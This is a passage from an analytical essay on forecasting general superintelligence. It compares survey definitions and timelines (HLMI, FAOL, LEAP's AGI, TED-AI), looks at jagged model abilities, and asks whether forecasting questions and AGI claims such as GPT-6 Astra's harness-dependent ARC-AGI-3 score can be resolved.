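The exam is better evidence that models and people find different things hard. Before Kelly and colleagues removed any questions for difficulty, people were most accurate on the visual questions (84 percent) and least accurate on those involving mathematics and step-by-step procedures (76 percent). The order was reversed for models, which scored 83 percent on the visual questions and 98 percent on mathematics and procedures. Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. An examiner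 can safely assume that a person who solves a hard logic puzzle can also count mugs, but can't assume this about a model.

Mistakes in visual perception made up 73 percent of all wrong answers across the 18 models, some of them weak, according to an AI judge that classified the mistakes. That share is less striking given that 58 percent of the questions included a picture. Changing how long a model thinks before it answers gives stronger evidence of separate abilities. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the thinking effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its consistency score fell from 97.5 to 55.1 percent on mathematics and procedures, but only from 69.9 to 66.8 percent on vision. We wouldn't expect such different effects if a single ability were behind both.

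Yet the two abilities are correlated across models. For the 18 models in the exam, the correlation between the consistency scores on mathematics and on vision is about 0.87. Models that score higher than others on mathematics usually score higher on vision too, even though most models are much worse at vision than at mathematics. But superintelligence depends on the level each ability has reached, which a correlation doesn't measure. Two abilities can be perfectly correlated and still reach the human level years apart. If every new model gained 30 points a year on one test and 10 on another, and both started at 20 percent, the first score would reach 80 percent after two years and the second after six.

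A weakness can also shrink quickly once developers address it. Claude Fable 5.1 had a consistency score of 31 percent on vision, and its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 62. Their scores on reasoning and language were 82 and 83, so the gap between the abilities narrowed from 51 points to 21. A forecaster therefore shouldn't assume that today's weak spots will still exist in 2035, or that developers will notice the next one.

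OpenAI found that its coding agents' success rates differ widely within a single line of work. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) measures how the agents are speeding up the company's own research. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the agents succeeded without human help in an estimated 79 percent of cases when they monitored training runs for problems, but in an estimated 25 percent when they wrote the code that runs finished models and delivers their answers to users. The figures cover August to mid-October 2026.

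Jaggedness means uneven ability at tasks that people find similarly hard, but watching a training run for faults may be easier than writing serving code for people as well as for AI. A fairer comparison would use tasks of each kind that take an engineer the same time. OpenAI grouped tasks by estimated human time, though for another purpose. From March to October, the success rate without human help rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. Both groups improved by about the same number of points. But OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to the agents, so the increase may not be entirely due to better AI.

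### Domains that nobody has tested

A factor analysis can't detect an ability that every model lacks. If all the models score zero on a test, their scores don't vary, so the test drops out of the calculation. GPT-4 and GPT-5, for example, both scored zero on long-term memory storage in the ten-domain profile of Hendrycks and colleagues. An analyst who found a perfect general factor among the other nine domains would still learn nothing from it about memory storage.

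Models from different companies seem to share weaknesses. *CogGym* (2026) compared AI models with people on published psychology experiments. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to succeed and fail at matching people's judgments in the same experiments. Agreement between the two models is poor evidence that either would do well at something new, because they may share the same weakness.

The choice of tests also hides some weaknesses. Zhu left the only benchmark with pictures out of his main analysis because too few models had scores on it. His general factor, which accounts for 79 percent of the variance, therefore describes performance on text, and models make many of their simplest mistakes with pictures. The tests he did include overlap so much, with an average correlation of 0.79, that a long list is hardly more informative than a short one. If one factor explained all of that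 correlation, a single test would have a correlation of 0.89 with the factor, and the average score on twelve tests would have a correlation of 0.99. Once a model has passed one test, passing eleven more of the same kind would add little evidence about the domains that none of them cover.

Zhu's predictions also needed some models' scores on the benchmark he was predicting. He used those scores to work out how the benchmark related to the others, then applied that relationship to the remaining models. A forecaster predicting whether AI will surpass the best diplomats has no such scores if nobody has tested any model on diplomacy.

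She also needs to know how successes in different domains will go together across possible futures, which a factor analysis doesn't measure. In her estimate for ten domains, the common cause across futures was whether current training methods keep working. In the contingent world, funding is also a common cause, since companies that keep raising money may succeed in every profitable domain, and a financial crash could stall them all at once. She could therefore reasonably treat the profitable domains as strongly linked even if no general ability exists. But that reason doesn't apply to domains without customers, and whether those count depends on her definition of superintelligence.

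Epoch AI suggests measuring how far ability spreads without deliberate work by giving models an unusual test that their developers haven't prepared for, and checking whether the scores follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't be sure which tests are unusual for a model. A developer could run a cleaner experiment by removing everything about one skill from the training data, training several models of different general ability, and measuring how well each performs that skill.

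## How much do forecasts change when the definition changes?

Researchers' forecasts differ by decades from one definition to another, and they don't always give the harder definition the later date. Which abilities a definition lists would hardly matter if AI reached every human ability at about the same time.

### Every task and every occupation

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports their answers to two very similar questions. One concerned high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other concerned full automation of labor (FAOL), which exists when "for any occupation, machines could be built" to do the work better and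 more cheaply than people. For both, respondents were told to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted on a jury, and to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

On average, the 1,714 researchers who answered the first question gave HLMI a 10 percent chance by 2027 and 50 percent by 2047. The 774 who answered the second gave FAOL a 10 percent chance by 2037 and 50 percent by 2116.

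FAOL should come no later than HLMI. A surgeon's job consists of tasks, such as reading scans, operating and talking to patients. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do all of the surgeon's tasks, and everyone else's too. So any outcome with HLMI by 2047 also has FAOL by 2047, and FAOL should be at least as probable. Yet HLMI had a 50 percent chance by 2047, while FAOL didn't reach even 20 percent until 2051, according to Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

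Different people answered the two questions, so this result could arise without any individual researcher being inconsistent. But AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so two groups of that size should have had similar views about AI. The gap was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the 2016 survey, describes the FAOL question as "logically similar" to the HLMI one.

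The 2024 preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* discussed the gap under the heading of a framing effect, in which the way a question is put changes people's answers. In the more cautious journal version, Grace and colleagues write that they "do not know what accounts for this gap" and mention two other differences between the questions.

Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This difference in wording probably explains little of the gap. Even if a disruption were certain to prevent FAOL, respondents would have needed to give it a 60 percent chance of happening to lower their forecast for 2047 from 50 percent to 20 percent, since 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.2.

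The other difference is that the FAOL respondents first predicted when machines could take over four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher). They then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated, and predicted a date for it. Machines can't do every job until they can do the hardest one, so someone who has just thought about a hard job, such as midwifery, may well give a later date than someone who reads "every task" and thinks of writing and coding. If this explains the gap, the FAOL answers are more carefully considered, although Adamczewski finds that the HLMI results have received far more coverage.

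Respondents may also have read "task" narrowly, as something like examining one scan. HLMI would then be easier to reach than FAOL, because a machine could be good at each small task and still be bad at running a hospital ward. That reading would explain the later date for FAOL, but it is hard to reconcile with the word "every", since running a ward is also a task.

AI Impacts doesn't appear to have published results from a newer survey in the series that could help explain the gap. In July 2025, Katja Grace wrote that the results of a 2024 survey "should be out soon", in reply to AlexChalk's forum post *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025).

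### Asking for a year or a probability

Researchers also gave different forecasts for the same definition depending on the format of the question. Half were asked how many years it would take for an event to reach a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance of having happened. The other half were asked for the probability that it would happen within a stated number of years. Grace and colleagues found that the 50 percent point for HLMI was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second.

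Adamczewski published the raw answers. The figures below are medians.

| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |

People who named the year by which HLMI had a 50 percent chance of arriving typically chose one 20 years away, but people who gave the probability of HLMI within 20 years typically said 30 percent. The format of the question therefore matters a lot, but it doesn't explain the gap between HLMI and FAOL, because FAOL looks much more distant in both formats.

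The published dates also depend on how analysts combine the answers. Each respondent supplied three points, such as a 10 percent chance in 5 years, 50 percent in 20 and 90 percent in 50. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's points, then averaged the probabilities for each year. Adamczewski used curves that pass exactly through the points, took the median probability instead of the average, and combined the HLMI and FAOL answers into a single forecast. The result was a 20 percent chance of full automation by 2048, 50 percent by 2073 and 80 percent by 2103.

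Using the median instead of the average makes a large difference when opinions are lopsided. If five people give probabilities of 0, 0, 2, 10 and 88 percent, the average is 20 percent but the median is only 2. For late dates, the average is lower than the median because a minority still think the event very unlikely. With the original method, FAOL doesn't reach 80 percent until 2843. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement, and chose it largely for convenience.

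He is moderately confident about combining the two questions. If HLMI and FAOL are the same event, combining them evens out a framing effect, and 2073 is a reasonable summary. But if the respondents had two different events in mind, 2073 is not their forecast for either one. A forecaster who averages her probabilities over several cutoffs for "virtually all" has the same problem.

### Raising the bar

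A 2018 survey gives cleaner evidence about definitions. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) asked people at three AI conferences what share of all the tasks humans were then paid to do AI could feasibly automate. The median answer was 21.5 percent at the time, 40 percent in five years and 60 percent in ten. The median forecasts gave a 50 percent chance that AI could automate 90 percent of tasks in 25 years and 99 percent in 50.

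The same group gave both forecasts at the same time, so only the threshold differed. They expected going from 90 to 99 percent to take another 25 years, as long as going from 21.5 to 90 percent. Someone who defines general superintelligence as beating people at "virtually all" tasks could mean either threshold. These are old forecasts of automation, so we can't infer from them how far apart the two dates would be for superintelligence today, but we can see that a few percentage points in a definition can change the forecast date a great deal.

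A definition can also require AI to outperform people by a wider margin. Grace and colleagues asked how likely AI was to be "vastly better" than humans in all professions within two years after HLMI, and within 30 years. The median answers were 10 percent for two years and 60 percent for 30. This is the survey question closest to general superintelligence.

We can estimate what these answers imply by treating them as one forecaster's views. She gives HLMI a 50 percent chance by 2047, and vastly better AI a 60 percent chance within 30 years of HLMI, whenever HLMI arrives. Her probability of vastly better AI by 2077 must be at least 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. It could be higher, because HLMI might arrive after 2047, say in 2060, and vastly better AI soon afterwards. If she starts from the FAOL date instead, the same calculation gives the same minimum of 30 percent, but by 2146.

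### AGI before 2100

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly collects predictions from AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and skilled forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers its eighth wave, from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The wave defined AGI as a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

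- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labor.

The median expert gave an 80 percent probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. Assuming that this would happen, the experts gave a median year of 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, also gave 80 percent, with a median year of 2047.

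The institute's heading for this result gives a median forecast that AGI "will occur by 2050", which is easy to read as a 50 percent chance by that year. But the date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. For a single forecaster who held all the experts' median views, the overall probabilities would be lower:

- by 2039, 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20
- by 2050, 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.40
- by 2065, 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60

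Her overall probability would reach 50 percent when her conditional probability reached 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625. That is halfway between 0.5 and 0.75, so if her conditional probability rises steadily from 2050 to 2065, the date is about 2057. This only approximates the panel's view, because the expert with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. Still, 2057 is a much better figure than 2050 to compare with a survey that didn't ask respondents to assume success.

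A footnote in the institute's post gives a second definition, describing the AGI question as being about the first year in which a commercial system does better than the best people on "the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". Beating the best people is harder than beating the 90th percentile, but the footnote sets no limit on cost. A system that beat the best people but cost a hundred times as much as a human worker could meet the footnote's definition and fail the main one, while a cheap system just above the 90th percentile could do the reverse. Neither probability is therefore an upper limit on the other.

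### Forecasts for 2027

The AI Futures Project expects much faster progress. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to beat top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. They call this Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI).

Most of their analysis is about an earlier milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher. AI reaches it roughly when a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. This definition doesn't need to list the skills that research requires, because the company would consider all of them when choosing. All the forecasters expected AI to reach this milestone in 2027.

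That forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, which matters because the same post urges companies to pause. Suppose a reader gives the milestone a 60 percent chance in 2027 without a slowdown and no chance with one. If she thinks a slowdown is 30 percent likely, her overall probability is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, or 42 percent.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts show how much dates can move while a definition stays the same. The project defines an Automated Coder as AI so useful for programming that an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. In August the project reported that its dates had become only slightly earlier. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, then gave the Superhuman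 AI Researcher a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. Less than three months later, the whole group thought it would probably arrive in 2027, because of METR's report on the acceleration of research at Anthropic.

In November, different methods also gave different dates for the same milestone. Lifland and colleagues' main model gave a median of February 2027 when restricted to scenarios that match METR's estimate of how much AI is speeding up progress. Extrapolating the recent improvement in AI's research judgment gave July or September 2027, and extrapolating what staff say about how much AI boosts their work gave mid-2028. These methods aren't independent, because they all assume that recent trends will continue in some form. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that the modeling might contain errors, though they doubted that any would change the main conclusions.

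### Which gaps can definitions explain?

The table also includes the 2012–2013 survey by Müller and Bostrom, which used the name HLMI for a much easier target.

| Definition | Respondents | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (Müller and Bostrom): most human professions, at least as well as a typical human | 170 AI researchers and theorists | 2012–2013 | 50% by 2040 |
| 90% of paid human tasks (Gruetzemacher and colleagues) | People at three AI conferences | 2018 | 50% in 25 years, or about 2043 |
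| 99% of paid human tasks (Gruetzemacher and colleagues) | The same people | 2018 | 50% in 50 years, or about 2068 |
| HLMI (Grace and colleagues): every task, better and more cheaply | 1,714 AI researchers | October 2023 | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
| FAOL (Grace and colleagues): every occupation, better and more cheaply | 774 AI researchers | October 2023 | 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 |
| HLMI and FAOL combined (Adamczewski) | Both of these groups | October 2023 | 20% by 2048, 50% by 2073, 80% by 2103 |
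| LEAP's AGI: 90th percentile on 90% of non-physical tasks, at up to five times the cost | LEAP's expert panel | April–May 2026 | 80% before 2100; about 40% by 2050 |
| TED-AI (Lifland and colleagues): better than top experts at virtually all tasks | The forecasters themselves | November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 |

A difference in difficulty can explain why two forecasts disagree only if the harder target has the later date. This is true of the two rows from Gruetzemacher and colleagues, which differ only in their threshold. With HLMI and FAOL, the harder target has the earlier date, so the gap must come from how people understood the questions or what they had been thinking about beforehand.

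The two versions of HLMI pass the test, since the harder one has a date seven years later. But the two forecasts were also made ten years apart by different respondents, and news about AI can move these dates by more than seven years. Researchers' 50 percent date for the harder HLMI moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 a year later, with the same definition.

Forecasters might also be placing AI about 25 years away out of habit. Müller and Bostrom noted that predictions about AI tend to cluster around that distance, whenever people make them. Their own survey's forecast was about 27 years away, the forecast for 90 percent of tasks was 25, and the 2023 forecast for HLMI was 24. It is suspicious that three targets of such different difficulty are all forecast to be about equally far away. But the 2016 survey put HLMI 45 years away, and forecasts for FAOL have never been close to 25 years.

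LEAP's AGI is easier to achieve than the HLMI of Grace and colleagues because it leaves out physical work, can fail at a tenth of the tasks in each occupation, and may cost more than a human worker. It may be harder in one way, since the "human workers" in the HLMI definition could be average ones, while LEAP's AGI has to match the 90th percentile. The LEAP experts also answered two and a half years later, after a great deal of progress. Yet their implied 50 percent date is about 2057, ten years later than the date for HLMI. The difference in definitions can't easily explain this later date. The two surveys also asked different experts, worded their questions differently, and combined the answers differently.

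The forecasts from LEAP and the AI Futures Project differ even more. The AI Futures Project's TED-AI must be better than top experts at virtually all tasks, which is harder than beating the 90th percentile at 90 percent of non-physical tasks, as LEAP's AGI must. But Lifland and colleagues gave TED-AI at least a 35 percent chance before 2028, while the LEAP figures imply only about a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039. LEAP also requires that the system be on sale, be affordable and convince most of the panel. Even if meeting those conditions took eleven years after TED-AI arrived, someone who accepted the AI Futures Project's forecast would give LEAP's AGI at least a 35 percent chance by the end of 2038. The two groups evidently disagree about how fast AI will improve.

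Some of this disagreement may be due to timing, because LEAP's experts answered six months before the METR report. Who was asked also matters. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. This is a reason to suspect that LEAP's dates are too late, but it is weak evidence about whether superintelligence will arrive before 2028.

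### Capability, deployment and transformation

In a report for the research organization RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) compare eight kinds of definition, from doing most economically valuable work to transforming society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. They also separate three stages that forecasters often confuse. The first is capability, when a system with certain abilities exists, probably inside the company that built it. The second is deployment, when widely used products or workflows include those abilities. The third is transformation, when AI measurably changes something like productivity, employment or national security on a large scale.

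A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. Sarma and colleagues point out that in American manufacturing, large productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. AI could spread much faster, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months and very capable AI might help deploy itself.

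The stages explain less about the table than they might seem to. HLMI, FAOL and TED-AI are all about capability, and LEAP's AGI adds only the requirement that people can buy the product. Sarma and colleagues mistakenly say that FAOL requires economic deployment as well as capability. That would explain the 69 years between the HLMI and FAOL dates, but the survey told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption. Some respondents may have made the same understandable mistake. Sarma and colleagues also attach Müller and Bostrom's wording for HLMI to the results of Grace and colleagues, who used the same name for a much higher standard.

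They are right in their broader conclusion that different definitions cause some of the disagreement about dates, but much of it remains when the definition is the same. They observe that people with similar training, who work in the same organizations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. The gap between Kokotajlo and Erdil is one example. Müller and Bostrom found another when they asked how likely superintelligence was within 30 years of HLMI. The median answer was 90 percent among people who had attended conferences on AGI and 50 percent among highly cited AI researchers.

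Respondents to the 2023 survey disagreed just as much. They all read the same definition and answered in the same format, but the middle 70 percent of their probabilities for HLMI within 20 years ran from 4 to 75 percent. Some of that spread could come from different ideas of what "every task" includes, but researchers also disagreed about a single job. Asked how likely it was that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043, the middle half gave answers from 30 to 90 percent.

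A survey could separate these causes better by giving the same people, on the same day, several definitions of increasing difficulty, presented in random order. For example, it could ask for the separate probabilities that AI will beat top experts at 90, 95 and 99 percent of a fixed list of tasks by 2035. Researchers could then measure how much each person's forecast changes with the definition, and how much people disagree about AI when the definition is held fixed.

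## Can a forecasting question capture general superintelligence and still be settled?

Forecasts for 2035 can be compared for accuracy only if someone can tell in 2035 what happened. Decision analysts check for this in advance with the clairvoyant test, which comes from Ronald Howard, a founder of their field. A question passes if a clairvoyant who knows every future fact could answer it without asking the forecaster what he meant.

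A forecasting question can be settled if a clairvoyant, who knows every future fact, could answer it without asking what it means. She could answer "Will the official weather station at Heathrow record 40°C or more in 2035?", but for "Will London have a hot summer in 2035?" she would have to ask how hot counts as hot, even though she would know the temperature of every street at every minute. "Will there be general superintelligence by the end of 2035?" has the same problem, because she would have to ask which domains count, how far ahead AI has to be, and how many exceptions to allow.

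A question that nobody needs answered can easily pass the test. "Will a company publish a press release with 'general superintelligence' in its title before 2036?" would pass, but a company could give that title to a press release about a chess program. In a class published by Edge (2015), the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who runs forecasting tournaments, said that tournament questions have to be "rigorously resolvable, which means they have to be micro", but that people want them to address "big macro questions". He proposed asking clusters of small questions that together bear on a large one.

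### A fixed list of tests

The forecasting website Metaculus has two long-running questions about when someone will devise, test and publicly announce a general AI system, one for a "weakly general" system and a harder one for a "general" system. *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the harder question on the forecasting site Manifold, gives the criteria in full.

| | "Weakly general" | "General" |
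|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to unmask the machine |
| Knowledge and language | Score 90% on a test of what the pronouns in tricky sentences refer to | Score 90% on average, and at least 75% in every subject, on a broad set of exam questions |
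| Mathematics or programming | Match the 75th percentile of students on SAT mathematics, after training on fewer than ten SAT exams | Solve 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Something practical | Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions |

In both cases, a single system must do everything on the list and be integrated enough to explain its own test answers.

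People still have to use judgment to apply the lists. Metaculus staff decide whether a Turing test was well designed, and somebody has to decide whether the model Ferrari is "satisfactorily" assembled. The harder question can also be settled by a "confident credible statement" from a system's developers that it meets the criteria, or by a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts. The clairvoyant could foresee either, but she would be reporting what people will say about the system, which may differ from what it can do.

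An exact question can also fail if it depends on a contest that ends. The Loebner Prize was a yearly chatbot contest that offered a silver medal for a chatbot that judges could not tell from a person in a text conversation. Nobody ever won the medal, and the last contest was in 2019. In Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), five forecasters gave a median date of July 2031. The question closed in March 2025 and resolved as ambiguous, presumably because there was no longer a contest that could award the medal. The "weakly general" question is less fragile because it requires only a test *of the type* that would win the medal, though somebody has to decide which tests are of that type.

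Both questions were still open in the second half of 2026. Metaculus then showed a median of September 2027 for the weakly general system, with the middle half of the forecast running from September 2026 to November 2029. The median for the general system was November 2030. Before that, the forecast for the easier question, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), had moved later even though AI had improved greatly. Its median was 2026 in early 2025 and June 2028 at some point in 2026.

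One possible reason is that the forecasters were partly predicting whether anyone would run the tests. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, said in February 2026 that AI had met three of the four criteria and only the Atari game remained. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) had rated the Turing test the hardest of the four because it was the only one with an opponent. But Mollick credited the three passes to three different models, and the question requires a single system to meet all four criteria. No company earns much by making its newest model play a 1984 game under the question's rules, so a system that could pass might exist for years before the question resolved.

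A question that relies on a list of criteria can also resolve too early. The web address of the "weakly general" question still contains its old title, which called the same target "artificial general intelligence". Traders on a tiny play-money Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, gave a 76 percent chance that the market's creator would not call the system that settles the harder question AGI.

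Forecasts for superintelligence make the mismatch clearer. Metaculus also asks how many months will pass between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI, and the median answer was 28. Counting 28 months from September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for a "general" system. This comparison is rough, since medians don't strictly add and far fewer people answered the question about months. The order of the dates doesn't necessarily mean the forecasters are confused, because a superintelligence that exists only as software might design a better car than any engineer but be unable to assemble a model car.

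### A judge's verdict

A question can name a judge instead of listing tests. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in its 2022 tournament, which had 169 participants, by asking when Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. According to a post Hadshar wrote with the institute, superforecasters' median probabilities were 1 percent by 2030, 20.5 percent by 2050 and 74.8 percent by 2100, while experts' were 3, 45.5 and 85 percent. The forecasts date from October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they are weak evidence of what well-informed people expect now.

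This design handles breadth well because Bostrom could consider abilities that nobody thought to list in 2022 and discount the results of a system that had merely trained for the tests. The clairvoyant could also answer the question, since she would know his verdict. But the forecaster has to predict Bostrom's judgment as well as AI progress. He might raise his standard as machines improve, or lower it after everyone around him has started using the word. A question that runs to 2100 also needs a rule for replacing him when he dies, since he was born in 1973.

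A panel can outlast any one judge, but it makes the answers harder to interpret. The institute's expert panel, LEAP, described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress. It asked its members what percentage of the panel would choose each, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23 percent, which the panel's first report presented as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed why that was a mistake.

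Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a probability of 0.23. She thinks that if it happens, most of the panel will recognize it with probability 0.9, and that if it doesn't, most of the panel will wrongly choose it anyway with probability 0.2. Her probability that most of the panel will choose "rapid" is

0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 0.36.

So a fairly small doubt about the judges raises 23 percent to 36. LEAP asked for a share of the panel, so it didn't ask for this probability either. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, compares LEAP's question to asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain Icelandic volcano has erupted again. They will almost all agree, so the true figure will be close to 0 or 100 percent.

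As titotal points out, the best answer to this kind of question depends on how the organizers score it. Someone who thinks an eruption is 51 percent likely should say 51 if they penalize the square of the error, but 100 if they penalize the plain size of the error, because 100 is slightly more likely than 0 to be exactly right. LEAP used squared errors, so an expert's answer would have equaled her probability of rapid progress if she expected a unanimous and correct panel and knew how to answer under that rule. Probably few panelists worked this out, and at least one superforecaster said he had misread the question.

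The institute corrected the wording in its report and defended the question on reasonable grounds. People in 2030 may well disagree about which scenario came true, so forecasters can be scored on predicting the panel's answers but not on predicting rapid progress itself. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend this approach more generally. Where nobody can score accuracy directly, they suggest measuring how well forecasters predict each other's judgments.

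But a score for predicting the panel doesn't show what the expert thinks about AI. Two experts might both expect half the panel to choose "rapid", one because she thinks rapid progress is as likely as not, and the other because he thinks the panel will answer at random. titotal would also ask for the expert's own probability of rapid progress, but score only her predictions about the panel. This adds one question and keeps the two beliefs separate. LEAP's later question about AGI also relies on what the panel will agree to, but it gives the panel a definition to apply, so the result depends less on changes in how people use the word.

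### Measured effects

A forecaster can avoid both lists and judges by predicting what superintelligence would do to the world. One question in the 2022 tournament was whether, in any year before 2100, the world's output would exceed 115 percent of the highest output in any earlier year. Comparing output with the record prevents a rebound from a slump from counting. If a pandemic cut output from 100 to 80 and it then recovered to 95, growth in the recovery year would be almost 19 percent, but that year would not count because output would still be below the old record.

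The same tournament therefore tried all three designs on superforecasters, at the same time, with very different results.

| Event | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 20.5% by 2050, 74.8% by 2100 |
| One system passes four tests, similar to those in the Metaculus questions | Even odds by 2060 |
| World output exceeds the previous record by more than 15% | 2.75% by 2100 |

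Most of these forecasters evidently expected AGI to arrive this century without a growth explosion. Metaculus forecasters seem to expect something similar. Their median forecast for world economic growth five years after AGI was 7.4 percent a year, more than double the recent rate but only about half the 15 percent that the tournament question required. This is weak evidence, since only 35 people answered. Still, superintelligence could exist without such growth if its developers kept it inside the company, governments restricted it, or it caused a disaster. Cheap robots might also raise growth above 15 percent without superintelligence.

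People may not answer a question as it is defined, even when the definition is exact. In a follow-up survey, the organizers asked the superforecasters for the probability of "transformative AI" by 2070, defined as the same 15 percent growth. The median was 3.8 percent. Their median for growth of that size by 2100, with no mention of transformative AI, was 3 percent. Experts gave 16 percent for 2070 and 10 percent for 2100. A consistent person can't give a higher probability to the earlier deadline, so at least some of them must have reacted to the label instead of the definition.

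Automated research is closer to what worries people about superintelligence, because an AI that improves AI is the first step in Good's intelligence explosion. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching for when AI systems have substantially automated more than 50 percent of AI research. The clairvoyant would need to know how to measure that percentage. Suppose a laboratory has 100 tasks and AI takes over the 60 shortest, which used to fill a fifth of the staff's working hours. AI has then automated 60 percent of the research if we count tasks, but 20 percent if we count hours. The laboratory also holds the records, and it may have commercial reasons to make the figure look large or political reasons to make it look small.

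### GPT-6 Astra

This became a practical matter in September 2026, when Brockman and Huang said of OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, that AGI had arrived. Revell (2026) reported Huang's declaration on September 8 in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*.

A question that named Huang as its judge would have been easy to settle, and it would have resolved months earlier. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* points out that this was his second such declaration of the year. OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 NVIDIA processors, with 400,000 more on the way. Huang could still be right about his customer's product, but Aguilera Briones argues that people assessing a definition of AGI should also examine who wrote it, who profits from a particular verdict and who has the authority to revise it. Forecasters should examine a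 question's judge in the same way.

The AGI Society compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades, from Turing's imitation game to a list of ten tasks by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who regard success at eight of them as strong evidence of generality. It couldn't reach a verdict, because there is no generally accepted test for AGI and many of the proposed tests had not been tried on Astra. For the imitation game, it had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models. OpenAI's definition of AGI didn't settle the question either. In October 2026 EconoTimes noted that OpenAI had published no result for Astra on GDPval, its test of economically valuable work.

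The strongest evidence came from ARC-AGI-3, in which a system has to work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games. But ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores, 62.7 percent with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9 percent with another. A harness is the software around a model, which controls things like its tools and what it remembers between requests, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains. The standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it selects, while the other preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, featured the 99.9 percent score.

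Suppose a forecaster had been asked in January whether any AI would score at least 90 percent on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026. Even a clairvoyant would have needed to ask which harness to use before answering, so the question was less exact than it sounds.

The standard harness is fairer for comparing models because it gives them all the same conditions. But it discards a model's reasoning after each move, which a person playing the game wouldn't do, and OpenAI had already argued in July that it hid what its models could do. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game on which no leading model had got past the first level under standard conditions. A forecaster who wants to know what AI will be able to do in practice should probably use the higher score, since customers will use the better harness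 too. The Next Web's headline overstates the harness's role, because a harness can't solve a puzzle without a model.

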